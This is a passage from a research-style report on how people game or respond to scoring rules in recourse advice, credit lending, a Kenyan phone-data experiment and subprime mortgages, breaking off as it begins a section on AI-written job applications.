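| Abstract, with one sign | 17% (2.28) | 23% (2.18) | 96% (3.32) |
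| Programming skill | 0% (1.34) | 0% (0.11) | 98% (11.23) |
| Covid screen | 0% (0.60) | 0% (0.54) | 95% (1.97) |

In every cell of the table, the original model accepted at least 95% of the people who followed the advice, so acceptance rates differed little between the methods. König and colleagues describe improvement under the first two methods as close to zero wherever gaming was possible and easy. That fits the skill and Covid data but is loose for the 17% and 23% results. Where gaming was impossible, these methods still helped fewer than half the people, because they recommend just enough change to reach the threshold, where the chance of a good outcome is about 50%.

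Real improvement cost more, and in the skill data it cost about a hundred times more than causal recourse. The size of that gap depends on the costs the researchers chose. They set each step in education or experience at 5 and each commit (a saved change to code) at 0.0001, so 50,000 commits cost as much as one step. But in the abstract data with one sign, improvement-focused advice with a 75% target cost slightly less than a counterfactual explanation (2.16 compared with 2.28).

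The team also trained new models on the original data to see whether they would accept people who had followed the same advice. For the first two methods, the new models accepted 60% to 86% of these people on three of the data sets, and over 90% on the Covid screen. Acceptance under improvement-focused advice hardly changed. This is a mild test, because the new models were not trained on data from anyone who had acted on the advice.

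All these results assume that the causal model is correct. An institution that used improvement-focused recourse with the wrong causal graph could do much worse.

### From improvement to acceptance

Someone who makes the effort to improve also wants to be accepted. If γ is the probability that an action leads to a favourable outcome and t is the decision threshold, König and colleagues prove that the probability of acceptance is at least

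(γ − t)/(1 − t)

The proof assumes that people who take the action have an average score of γ. Let η be the share of them who are accepted. Accepted people's scores are at most 1 and rejected people's are at most the threshold t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people who take the action are accepted. The guarantee weakens quickly if γ falls or t rises, dropping to 50% with γ = 0.75 and t = 0.5, or with γ = 0.95 and t = 0.9.

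With group-based advice, an ordinary accurate model satisfies the condition on the average score if there are no hidden common causes and people who act end up resembling cases in the training data. With individualised advice, it may not, because the model receives only a person's new inputs, not their old ones. In one of König and colleagues' examples, the outcome is either equal to the cause or one higher, and the sign is either equal to the outcome or one higher, up to a maximum of 2. If a person's cause is 0 and their sign is 2, both increases must have happened, so raising the cause to 1 will certainly raise the outcome to 2. But the model then receives only a cause of 1 and a sign of 2, which could also belong to someone with an outcome of 1.

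König and colleagues therefore propose a separate predictor for people who reapply, which also uses their earlier inputs and the action they took. To make individual guarantees, an institution would have to keep its rejected applications.

The bound also assumes that the threshold stays fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies cases with a limited number of places, where the threshold rises if many people follow the advice. Some of them then miss out even though the scoring model hasn't changed.

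### Advice that fails after the model is refitted

Most institutions retrain their models from time to time, and the new data will include people who followed the earlier advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues ask when the advice will still work after retraining. They call a method of recourse *performatively valid* if the best possible refitted model still accepts everyone whom the old model accepted after they followed the advice, regardless of how much of the new data comes from people who followed it.

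Advice is safe if, given someone's current inputs, knowing that they acted on it doesn't help predict their outcome. If there are no hidden common causes, this condition can fail only if the advice changes a sign of the outcome, or if a sign influences who gets the advice or what it recommends.

In the worked example, the advice leads applicants to change a sign of skill. Applicants who naturally have C = −1 and S = 1 have a 50% chance of being skilled enough, which is exactly the threshold for acceptance. Those who reach that point by generating coding activity have a lower chance, 24% if they started from S = 0. The advice that requires the least change moves people exactly to the threshold, so even a few of them bring the average below 50%. The refitted model then rejects everyone at that point, including people whose activity is genuine.

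A sign's influence on the advice is harder to see, and it can make advice fail even when people act on a cause. In another example from the 2025 paper, half of the applicants for a programming job have a degree. Applicants' autonomy, which the employer can't see, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are.

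The model accepts everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified. It also accepts people who have no degree but are active on GitHub, all of whom are qualified. It rejects people with neither, whose autonomy must be 0.55 or less. If they then earn a degree, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the people with degrees, the share of degree-holders who are qualified falls to about 48%, and the refitted model rejects all degree-holders.

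The degree improved some people's skill, so the advice to get one was not pure gaming. The advice failed because the model had used GitHub activity to identify the applicants with the least autonomy, which isn't recorded in the data. Group-based improvement-focused recourse with a 50% target would have recommended the degree, because 55% of people would be qualified if everyone had one. The individualised version would not have recommended it, because it would have used the applicant's lack of GitHub activity to estimate that they had only an 18% chance of being qualified with the degree.

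König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid. The first is that the unobserved influences change between applications, as the weather might between daily assessments of a patient's mood. The second is that a person's inputs give the same information about those influences before and after the action. Many common equations meet this second condition, including the linear ones in the worked example.

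The researchers then tested the methods on five artificial data sets and one based on college admissions, where the aim was to predict students' first-year grades. They fitted a linear causal model to the real admissions data and simulated applicants from it. They made the sign easier to change than the cause, and every rejected applicant in the sample followed the advice they were given. These applicants supplied a third of the data for the refitted model.

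In the admissions data, the refit reduced acceptance among people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse by 79 to 81 percentage points. The fall was at least 85 points on four of the artificial data sets and between 1 and 16 points on the fifth. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance did not fall on any of them. The admissions figure is a severe case because fewer people would follow such advice in practice, and some would find it easier to change the cause. The 1-point falls show that changing a sign doesn't always invalidate the advice.

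### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

Improvement-focused recourse changes the advice but not the classifier. An institution could instead design the classifier so that people who respond to it improve their true outcomes. This approach belongs to *strategic classification*, the study of classifiers whose subjects can spend money or effort to change their inputs. The original formulation assumes that these changes never affect the true outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) is one of several works that drop this assumption.

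Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, measure the incentive that a classifier f creates by its effect on the average outcome:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

If I(f) is positive, the classifier rewards improvement; otherwise it rewards gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a classifier can count as rewarding improvement even if many people game it.

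In Miller and colleagues' running example, an employer favours applicants who contribute to open-source software. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. Both explanations could fit the same data, but the employer's rule produces better programmers only in the second case. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, so even plausible guesses about causes can be wrong.

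Anyone who can reliably design classifiers that reward improvement can provably also work out the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. Suppose a procedure takes data and a description of how hard each variable is to change, and either produces a classifier that rewards improvement or reports that none exists. An analyst knows that an arrow joins A and B but doesn't know which way it points. The analyst treats B as the outcome and specifies that people can change only A. If A affects B, some change in A will raise B, so the procedure produces a classifier. If B affects A, no change in A can raise B, so the procedure reports that none exists. The analyst can repeat this test to find the direction of every other arrow.

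The proof assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change in the first will raise the second on average. This holds for a broad class of models in which noise is added to each variable. Observational data usually can't show which of two variables affects the other, so the procedure must get causal knowledge from other sources, such as experiments or assumptions. The result means that a designer who ignores causes is unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the task is computationally hard.

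Removing all signs from the model does not replace this knowledge. Miller and colleagues show, with the same linear equations as the worked example, that a classifier based on a sign alone can reward improvement. Suppose the employer scores applicants only on coding activity. If training makes activity easier to produce, an applicant's best response includes some training, and skill rises. If training does not make activity easier, applicants only inflate their activity. Which of the helpful actions in the graph people choose therefore depends on the effort involved.

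### When nobody knows the graph

Few institutions have a causal graph of their applicants, as König and colleagues concede in their 2022 paper. They add that it is difficult to test for hidden common causes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that sort inputs in advance, and proposes a model that allows for both manipulation and improvement without sorting the inputs first.

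Some inputs are neither causes nor signs. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that education might predict loan repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both. In that case, more education would not make anyone more likely to repay, so a builder should treat such an input like a sign. Other inputs may be both cause and sign. For example, programmers may contribute to open-source projects because they are skilled, and become more skilled by contributing. The standard graphs used here don't allow such loops.

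*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) raises the problem that people often can't change an input directly and instead change something unobserved behind it. For example, a lender's count of accounts in good standing can rise because an applicant's finances have improved or because the applicant has opened dummy accounts. The count itself can't be classified as a cause or a sign, because the answer depends on how it rose. A model's builder can instead list the ways an input might change and classify those.

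To do this, the builder only needs to know whether any chain of arrows leads from a given action to the outcome, not the whole graph. An experiment can test this. An employer who wonders whether open-source work improves skill could help a random selection of applicants do some, then test all the applicants later.

Leemann and colleagues try to avoid causal graphs. They assume that a model's scores go to human experts who make the final decision, and they treat that decision as the true label. Good advice must then change the experts' decision as well as the model's prediction. In their experiments, making the model more accurate and robust often helped more with this than changing how the advice was generated. The approach depends on the experts' judgement, and they may also mistake a sign for the outcome.

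### The predictive value of signs

Removing signs can make a model less accurate. In the worked example, the best rule using both training (the cause) and coding activity (the sign) classifies 83% of applicants correctly. Accuracy is 75% with training alone and 80% with coding activity alone, so the sign is a better predictor than the cause.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how much people's behaviour will change. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports a simulated study of lung cancer, with smoking, diet and lung volume as inputs. A model with all three inputs did slightly better than one with only smoking and diet when the new patients came from the same kind of observational study. The smaller model did better in a simulated randomised trial, where the relationships between the inputs were different.

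Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier based only on causes can even be perfect after people adapt, if hidden influences are limited and people are willing to do enough to overcome them. Suppose that U in the worked example could only lie between −1 and 1. An employer who ignored coding activity and required C to be at least 1 would accept only people who were certain to be skilled enough. People with C between −1 and 1 might already be skilled enough, but they would have to train until C reached 1 to be accepted. If they all did, the employer would make no mistakes.

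This rule is demanding because some of those people were already skilled enough and would still have to train. It also works only if U is bounded. When U is normally distributed, as in the original example, no amount of required training can guarantee skill, because an applicant could be unlucky enough to fall short.

Improvement-focused recourse avoids the loss of accuracy by keeping signs in the model but leaving them out of the advice. But people don't have to follow the advice. A visitor who works out that the infection screen relies on symptoms can still take cough drops, even if the hospital recommends vaccination.

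### Gaming an unjust rule

A causal graph can show whether an action changes the outcome, but not whether the decision rule is fair. Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge adaptation from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that influencing a decision rule can be a legitimate form of control for the people subject to it, whether or not they improve.

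The algorithm that used medical cost to measure need partly supports this argument. A very sick patient with low past spending could book extra appointments to raise their predicted cost. This is gaming, but it would correct an error, since the patient was already as sick as others the programme had admitted. It would be better for the hospital to replace the label, but the patient can't do that.

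Gaming can also harm people outside the dispute, as when the retrained infection screen turned away healthy visitors. A person who thinks a rule is unjust may therefore have more use for an explanation than for recourse. König and colleagues imagine someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might get them in, but it would hide the reason for the refusal. A counterfactual explanation would reveal that reason by showing that the model would have predicted a lower risk for someone from a different country.

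## Credit: estimating how borrowers and lenders respond to a score

How many people game a rule depends on how much they value acceptance and how much effort or money it takes to change their inputs. Strategic classification models this as a game with two moves. The lender publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes their inputs if the gain is worth the effort or expense. Because the lender moves first, it can account for applicants' likely responses when choosing the rule.

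For this, the model needs estimates of the applicants' costs, which researchers in Kenya measured in a field experiment that imitated a lending app. Even good estimates won't protect a model if someone other than the applicant changes their behavior, as happened in the American mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders changed how they chose borrowers.

### A published cutoff

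Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a credit score of at least 600, and scores predict repayment well as long as nobody tries to change them. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant. Each extra point costs 0.1 and doesn't make the applicant any more likely to repay. Once the lender publishes its cutoff, applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get accepted, so everyone who started at 590 or above is accepted.

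The lender can respond by raising the cutoff to 610. Applicants who start between 600 and 610 will pay to reach it, and those below 600 won't, because it would cost them more than acceptance is worth. The lender again accepts only the applicants it intended to, but an applicant who starts at 605 has to spend 0.5, half the value of being accepted, to get credit that their original score should have earned.

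This remedy works only if everyone faces the same cost. Suppose half the applicants have a cost of 0.05 per point, perhaps because they know more about how scores work. They will raise their scores by up to 20 points, so a cutoff of 610 now lets in those who started at 590 or above. A cutoff of 620 keeps out the low-cost applicants who started below 600, but it also shuts out high-cost applicants who started between 600 and 610.

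The table assumes 100 applicants in every ten-point band, with half facing each of the two costs. Spending is measured in units of the value of one acceptance.

| Published cutoff | Accepted, but started below 600 | Rejected, but started at 600 or above | Spending by those who started at 600 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 610 | 50 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 615 | 25 | 25 | 53.1 |
| 620 | 0 | 50 | 75 |

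No single cutoff restores the intended group. Between 610 and 620, raising the cutoff by one point excludes five applicants who started below 600 and can easily raise their scores, but also five who started above 600 and find it harder to raise theirs.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

The lender and its applicants may disagree about which of these cutoffs is best. Suppose everyone who started at 600 or above would repay and nobody else would, and that the lender again gains $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default. A cutoff of 610 costs the lender $20,000 in defaults, while 620 costs it $5,000 in lost business, so it will choose 620. This is the worst cutoff in the table for applicants who would repay, because it turns 50 of them away and makes the others spend the most.

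The social-cost objection to strategic classification is that a rule that anticipates gaming can be more accurate for its owner because it burdens honest people with proving themselves. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, observe that a firm may be satisfied when everyone wastes effort on gaming a test, even though a planner who cared about social welfare would not be. Their method lets a designer minimise the sum of prediction error and the burden on applicants. A lender has no commercial reason to include that burden unless it drives customers away.

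The stricter rule also burdens applicants unequally. At a cutoff of 620, a low-cost applicant who starts at 605 raises their score at a cost of 0.75 and gets the loan. A high-cost applicant with the same starting score would face a cost of 1.5, and so goes without the loan. If cost depends on money, free time or familiarity with the credit system, the stricter rule favours people who already have more of these.

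### Unequal ability to game

A cutoff of 610 leads 150 people to raise their scores to exactly 610. Of these, 100 started at 600 or above and 50 started below 600. A lender that sees so many applicants at its cutoff can tell that people are gaming the rule, but not which of them started below 600.

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call information like this "muddled". A high score may mean someone is a good borrower or is good at raising their score. If everyone were equally good at raising their score, it would still rank people correctly, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest model.

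Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a designer can recover some of the lost information by making the decision depend less steeply on the data. For example, suppose a lender sets each applicant's credit limit at α + βx, where x is the single input the applicant presents. The ideal limit is the input the applicant would have had without gaming, which has variance 1, plus unpredictable noise. Without gaming, the best weight β would be 1.

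As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, inflating the input by a costs the applicant ca²/2, so the applicant inflates it by β/c. Now let c differ between people, and call 1/c a person's gaming ability. If gaming ability has variance σ² and is unrelated to anything else, and the lender sets α to cancel the average inflation, the mean squared error is the unavoidable noise plus

(1 − β)² + β⁴σ²

The first term is the error from giving the input less weight than would be best without gaming. The second is the error from differences in gaming ability, and it shrinks quickly as the weight falls. With σ² = 2, a weight of 1 gives an error of 2, and a weight of 0.5 gives the lowest possible error, 0.375. If everyone has the same gaming ability, σ² is zero and the best weight is still 1.

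The lender has to keep the weight at 0.5 even after new data come in. People game less at that weight, so the input becomes more informative, and an ordinary regression on the new data would give a weight of 0.67. Frankel and Kartik describe the designer as committed to "underutilizing" the data. A lender that instead starts with a weight of 1 and refits after every round would move to 0.33, then 0.82, then 0.43, and eventually settle near 0.59. The error there is 0.41, far lower than the error of 2 at the starting weight but higher than the 0.375 from committing to 0.5.

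A flatter rule also helps applicants. In this model, each person's spending on gaming is proportional to β², so halving the weight β cuts that spending by three quarters. Raising a cutoff also anticipates gaming, but it hurts honest applicants. A lender can use a smooth rule to set a credit limit, but not always when it has to say yes or no.

The ability to game a score may also be related to whether a borrower repays. If people who can easily inflate an input are also better borrowers, their inflated inputs carry useful information, and the lender may want to give the input more weight. Similarly, in Michael Spence's 1973 model of job applicants, a qualification that takes effort or money to get can reveal ability because able people find it easier to get. A lender therefore needs to know how hard the input is to inflate on average, how this varies between people, and whether those who find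 it easy are good borrowers.

### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Lenders in many developing countries offer "digital credit", small loans that an app approves by analysing how applicants use their phones. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Customers have learned to adjust their behaviour to the apps' approval rules. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for bigger loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

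In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested whether a rule could withstand this kind of behaviour if its designer first measured how hard it was to game. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built an app called Smart Sensing and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as the number of calls they made and how often they charged the battery.

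Financial regulations did not allow loans in the experiment, so the app instead predicted traits such as income and intelligence, which the researchers had measured in a survey when people joined. The app paid participants more if their phone use resembled that of someone with the trait.

The study ran in weekly rounds. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal phone use. In other weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a payment for one behaviour. One offer was 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Some offers instead deducted money for a behaviour, to test whether people would do less of it. Because the offers were random, the researchers could compare behaviour across them to measure how strongly people responded to the payments.

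The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount a costs ca²/2, as in the example above, and estimated c for each behaviour. Responses rose roughly in proportion to the payment, as this formula implies, although people reacted less to deductions. The table converts some of the estimates into the cost of ten extra actions in a week for a participant without advanced technical skills.

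| Behaviour | Estimated c (US cents per action squared) | Cost of ten extra |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 56 cents |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | $3.02 |

Most of this is unsurprising, since texts are cheaper than calls and people can more easily make calls than get others to call them. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts.

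The individual estimates are rough. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week, but the standard error was 16.1. At the other extreme, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, give a c of 184 billion for the share of time a participant spends within half a kilometre of the Busara office. Such a large number can safely be taken to show only that hardly anyone changed how much time they spent there.

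People also differed in how easily they changed their behaviour. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier than others. Most of the variation came from differences the researchers could not observe. When they included these differences, they estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Testing rules that expect to be gamed

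In the last stage, the app offered participants money if it classified them as a certain type of person, such as up to 1,000 shillings for high earners. The researchers compared two rules for each trait. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak inputs, on the assumption that people would go on using their phones as before. For the cost-aware rule, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond to it, and chose the weights that would work best after that response. Both rules used at most three behaviours so that participants could understand them.

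For some cost functions, even a near-optimal rule of this kind is NP-hard to find, which means that no known algorithm can always find one in a reasonable time. Björkegren and colleagues avoided this problem by using linear rules and the simple cost formula.

For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The cost-aware rule added 0.54 cents for each call made and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It replaced texts received with texts sent or received in the evening, which are somewhat harder to change.

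The researchers also randomly chose who could see the rule. Some participants learned only which trait would earn them money. Others saw the exact formula and had a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. People who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of their estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who could see it.

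The next table shows how far the payments typically were, in dollars, from what each person should have earned for their actual trait (the root mean squared error). The payments averaged between $3 and $4 a week.

| | Standard rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, rule hidden | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Income, rule disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 |
| All eight traits, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| All eight traits, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

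Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23% across all the traits (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing cost-aware rules instead limited the increase to 9.3% over the hidden standard rules (standard error 4.2 points). The 2020 version by Björkegren and colleagues, which used only three traits, put this second increase at about 8%. The cost-aware rule performed 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden.

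Across all traits, the difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but for income alone, with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The cost model forecast a 9.8% loss from disclosing the cost-aware rules, which was close to the actual loss. It greatly overestimated the error for the standard rules, forecasting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. The model is therefore better for deciding which rule will withstand disclosure than for predicting how badly a vulnerable rule will fail.

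### What a lender can take from the experiment

The 23% figure may not carry over to loan repayment. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so the rules for these two traits had little accuracy to lose, and paying everyone the same amount would probably have done about as well. Some of the other traits were measures of phone use, such as how many texts a person sent in an early week. The rules for those traits may have relied heavily on texts, which are very cheap to send. A lender whose inputs predict better could lose more or less information, depending on how easily borrowers can change those inputs.

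The experiment also differed from real lending in two ways. The researchers knew every participant's true trait, whereas a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Participants also had only a week to respond to each offer, while borrowers can spend months learning what works and telling one another about it. The researchers tried to make up for the short time by discussing with participants beforehand how they might change different behaviours.

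As the 2020 version acknowledges, the method excludes behaviours that cause the outcome, so it treats every response as gaming. A lender that applied it to an input such as paying down debt might reduce the weight on something that makes borrowers more reliable, and so discourage improvement. The lender should therefore first separate inputs that cause the outcome from those that only indicate it, and use the cost estimates only for the indicators.

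Within those limits, the experiment supports measuring how hard each input is for people to change, rather than using either of two simpler approaches. One is to drop any input that people can easily change. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations with the Kenyan data, this made the rules harder to game but discarded useful information, and in extreme cases it left nothing predictive enough to use. The other is to keep the rule secret and refit it regularly. After about four rounds, repeated refitting came close to the rule that accounts for how hard inputs are to change, but then it got worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than a rule that was never refitted.

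Few lenders could run an experiment like this, so the researchers also surveyed 171 people, including academics, Busara staff and online workers in the United States, about how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by the answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured ones, but they still helped in one of the two cases in the 2026 appendix. For income, the model predicted an error of $3.88 for a disclosed standard rule, $3.64 for a rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. For intelligence, the survey made no useful difference.

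### Raising a credit score without becoming a better borrower

Most American lenders use credit scores that draw on a person's borrowing history and leave out income and assets. The best known is the FICO score, which Fair Isaac Corporation designed to rank people by their chance of a bad credit event, from a missed payment to bankruptcy, over the next two years. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) cites 1993 research in which the score's ability to predict mortgage default fell by about a quarter when the period was extended to between three and five years.

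Many people try to raise their scores. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Some of the usual advice, such as paying bills on time, would also make someone a better borrower, but other methods change only the credit record.

One such method uses authorised-user status. An American cardholder can add someone to an account as an authorised user, who can spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's history may then appear in that person's credit file. Parents often add their children, but some companies sell places on strangers' accounts that have long, clean records. The buyer's score can rise even though their income, debts and habits haven't changed.

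FICO announced in 2007 that its next scoring model would ignore authorised-user accounts. It reversed this in 2008 and said it would try to filter out the purchased ones instead. Ignoring all the accounts would have stopped the trade, but it would also have lowered the scores of people with a genuine connection to the cardholder, such as spouses who share a card. The lender with the dummy accounts had the same problem.

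This kind of filter deters gaming by making it more expensive. If companies have to disguise their customers as relatives, places cost more and fewer people buy them. Those who still buy will tend to be the people with the most to gain, such as applicants just below a lender's cutoff, and those who care least about the price.

### When lenders stopped looking beyond the score

A default model can also fail even if borrowers behave as they did before. In the subprime mortgage market, which served Americans with poor credit records, lenders began to securitise more of their loans, meaning they sold them to investors instead of keeping them. The share of new subprime loans that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

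Rajan and colleagues distinguish between hard information, such as a credit score, which a lender can pass on to an investor, and soft information, which an investor can't verify. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* (2009) gives examples of soft information, such as how secure a borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming up. A lender has good reason to collect this information if it keeps its loans, but if it sells them, the price depends only on the hard information, so it gains nothing by paying to collect more.

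Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, and 80 of them would repay. The lender gains $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $400 on each default, so lending to all of them earns it nothing. If it spends $20 interviewing each applicant, it can identify and turn away 15 of the 20 who would default. It then makes $8,000 on good loans, loses $2,000 on bad ones and spends $2,000 on interviews, for a profit of $4,000.

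Now suppose that investors buy every loan at this score for the same price. Interviews still cost $2,000, and every applicant the lender turns away is a lost sale, so the lender stops interviewing. The default rate among borrowers with this score rises from 6% (5 out of 85) to 20%. A model trained on the earlier loans will still predict 6%, because the applicants and their scores haven't changed. It learned the default rate among people whom loan officers had screened and approved, and none of its inputs records whether that screening took place.

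Uday Rajan, quoted by the University of Michigan, says "the hard information can mean something very different across these two worlds". Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in past data can stop holding when a policy change alters people's behaviour.

### Evidence from subprime loans, 1997–2006

Nobody can directly observe how much soft information lenders collected, so Rajan and colleagues looked for its effects on interest rates. If a loan officer knows more about borrowers than their scores show, two people with the same score will often pay different rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home) explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates for people with the same score also became more alike, and did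 so faster at scores below 600, where lenders have the most reason to look beyond the score.

The 2015 journal version of *The failure of models that predict failure*, by Rajan, Seru and Vig, argues that lenders came to set interest rates only on the variables they reported to investors, and ignored other information relevant to credit. On this account, they could make loans that looked good on the reported variables even when the unreported ones suggested a worse borrower. The average FICO score of subprime borrowers in the 2009 draft's data rose from 611 to 636 over the period, so anyone who judged the loans by that number would have thought they were getting safer.

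To test the effect on predictions, the researchers fitted a model to loans issued between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans. The model predicted default within two years from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and other loan terms. They then applied it to loans issued from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70%.

The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew as securitisation increased. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, which was 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted on average. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. For loans issued from 2003 on, they were also larger when the borrower had supplied little documentation of income and assets. Lenders would have learned the most from soft information about these borrowers.

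As a check, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the earliest loans and used it to predict defaults on low-documentation loans issued in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had grown much. The average error was close to zero, so the model worked from one year to the next while lenders' incentives stayed roughly the same.

### House prices and other explanations

Falling house prices explain part of the failure but not all of it, because the model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, and national house prices did not fall within two years of those loans. For the last two years of loans, the researchers also tested two versions of the model that had more data. The first was refitted each year on all earlier loans. The second was refitted the same way and also given the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster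 could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points each version underpredicted defaults.

| Year of loan | Fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed less than half of the error in each year because the new data still included many loans from the period when lenders screened more carefully. House prices explained much of the rest, particularly for 2006. The remaining 5 to 6 points are consistent with a loss of soft information, but anything else that made borrowers riskier without changing the model's inputs would produce the same error.

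Rajan and colleagues considered one such possibility, that securitisation gave lenders cheaper funds and so let them lend profitably to riskier people. If so, lenders should have charged the riskier borrowers more, and rates for people with the same score should have spread out, but those rates moved closer together.

Another possible explanation is that borrowers manipulated their credit scores. The researchers reasoned that an artificially raised score should drop soon after the borrower gets the loan. In a second dataset that tracked scores over time, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the default model's errors were larger for borrowers with low scores. Drops were equally common among borrowers with full and with little documentation. This is good evidence that short-lived manipulation did not cause the pattern, though the test would miss any manipulation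 that lasted more than a year. The researchers add that a careful lender could often have spotted manipulation in the full credit report, so a failure to notice it would be a sign that lenders had stopped looking.

The study's main weakness is that it has no data on how many loans each lender sold. It compares years instead, and much else in the mortgage market changed between 1997 and 2006. The case for the lenders' role rests on two results taken together: rates came to depend on the score, and the errors appeared where soft information should matter most.

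Rating agencies used similar models to judge securities backed by these loans. In November 2007, after the losses had begun, Standard & Poor's changed its model to rely less on the FICO score and raised its predictions of default on loans without documentation by about 60%. Rajan and colleagues also checked whether the top-rated securities had larger cushions against loss in the pools where a default model would have been most mistaken. They found little relationship, which suggests that the agencies either did not notice the change in lending or disregarded it.

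More data would not have solved the problem, because older loans can make the model worse if they come from a market in which lenders still checked applicants. A rule like the one in Kenya would not have helped either, because it accounts only for how applicants will respond. Model builders also have to ask what the people who approve loans know that the model doesn't, and whether those people will still have a reason to find it out once the model is in use. Where that reason has weakened, Rajan and colleagues recommend especially cautious estimates of default until enough loans from the new period have been repaid or defaulted.

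## Hiring: testing whether application text still predicts good work

The change in hiring has come from applicants, whereas in the subprime market it came from lenders, who stopped collecting the information behind credit scores while the scores stayed the same. Since late 2022, almost anyone has been able to produce a polished, job-specific letter in seconds. Employers and screening models trained on older applications may therefore receive better letters from people who are no better at the work.

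### Why tailored letters were informative

A letter written for one particular job is a sign of ability if able applicants find it easier to write than less able ones do, which is the condition in Spence's signalling model. Suppose a tailored letter improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth $4. An able applicant quickly grasps what the job involves and can write the letter in time worth $2, while a less able one would need time worth $6. Only able applicants will write one, so an employer who receives a tailored letter knows that the applicant is able.

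A writing tool then lets able and less able applicants produce the letter with almost no effort, and everyone sends one. If half the applicants are able, the share of able people among those who send tailored letters falls from 100% to 50%, although nobody's ability has changed. Any less able applicants who get through have gamed the employer's rule, even if they meant no deception. Once employers notice, they stop rewarding the letters, and able applicants lose a way to stand out.

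Real letters never sorted people this well. Measuring what employers have lost is easier if we separate the text score (how closely a letter fits the job), employers' reliance on that score, and the quality of the completed work. Only the quality of the work measures the target outcome.

### A writing tool on Freelancer.com

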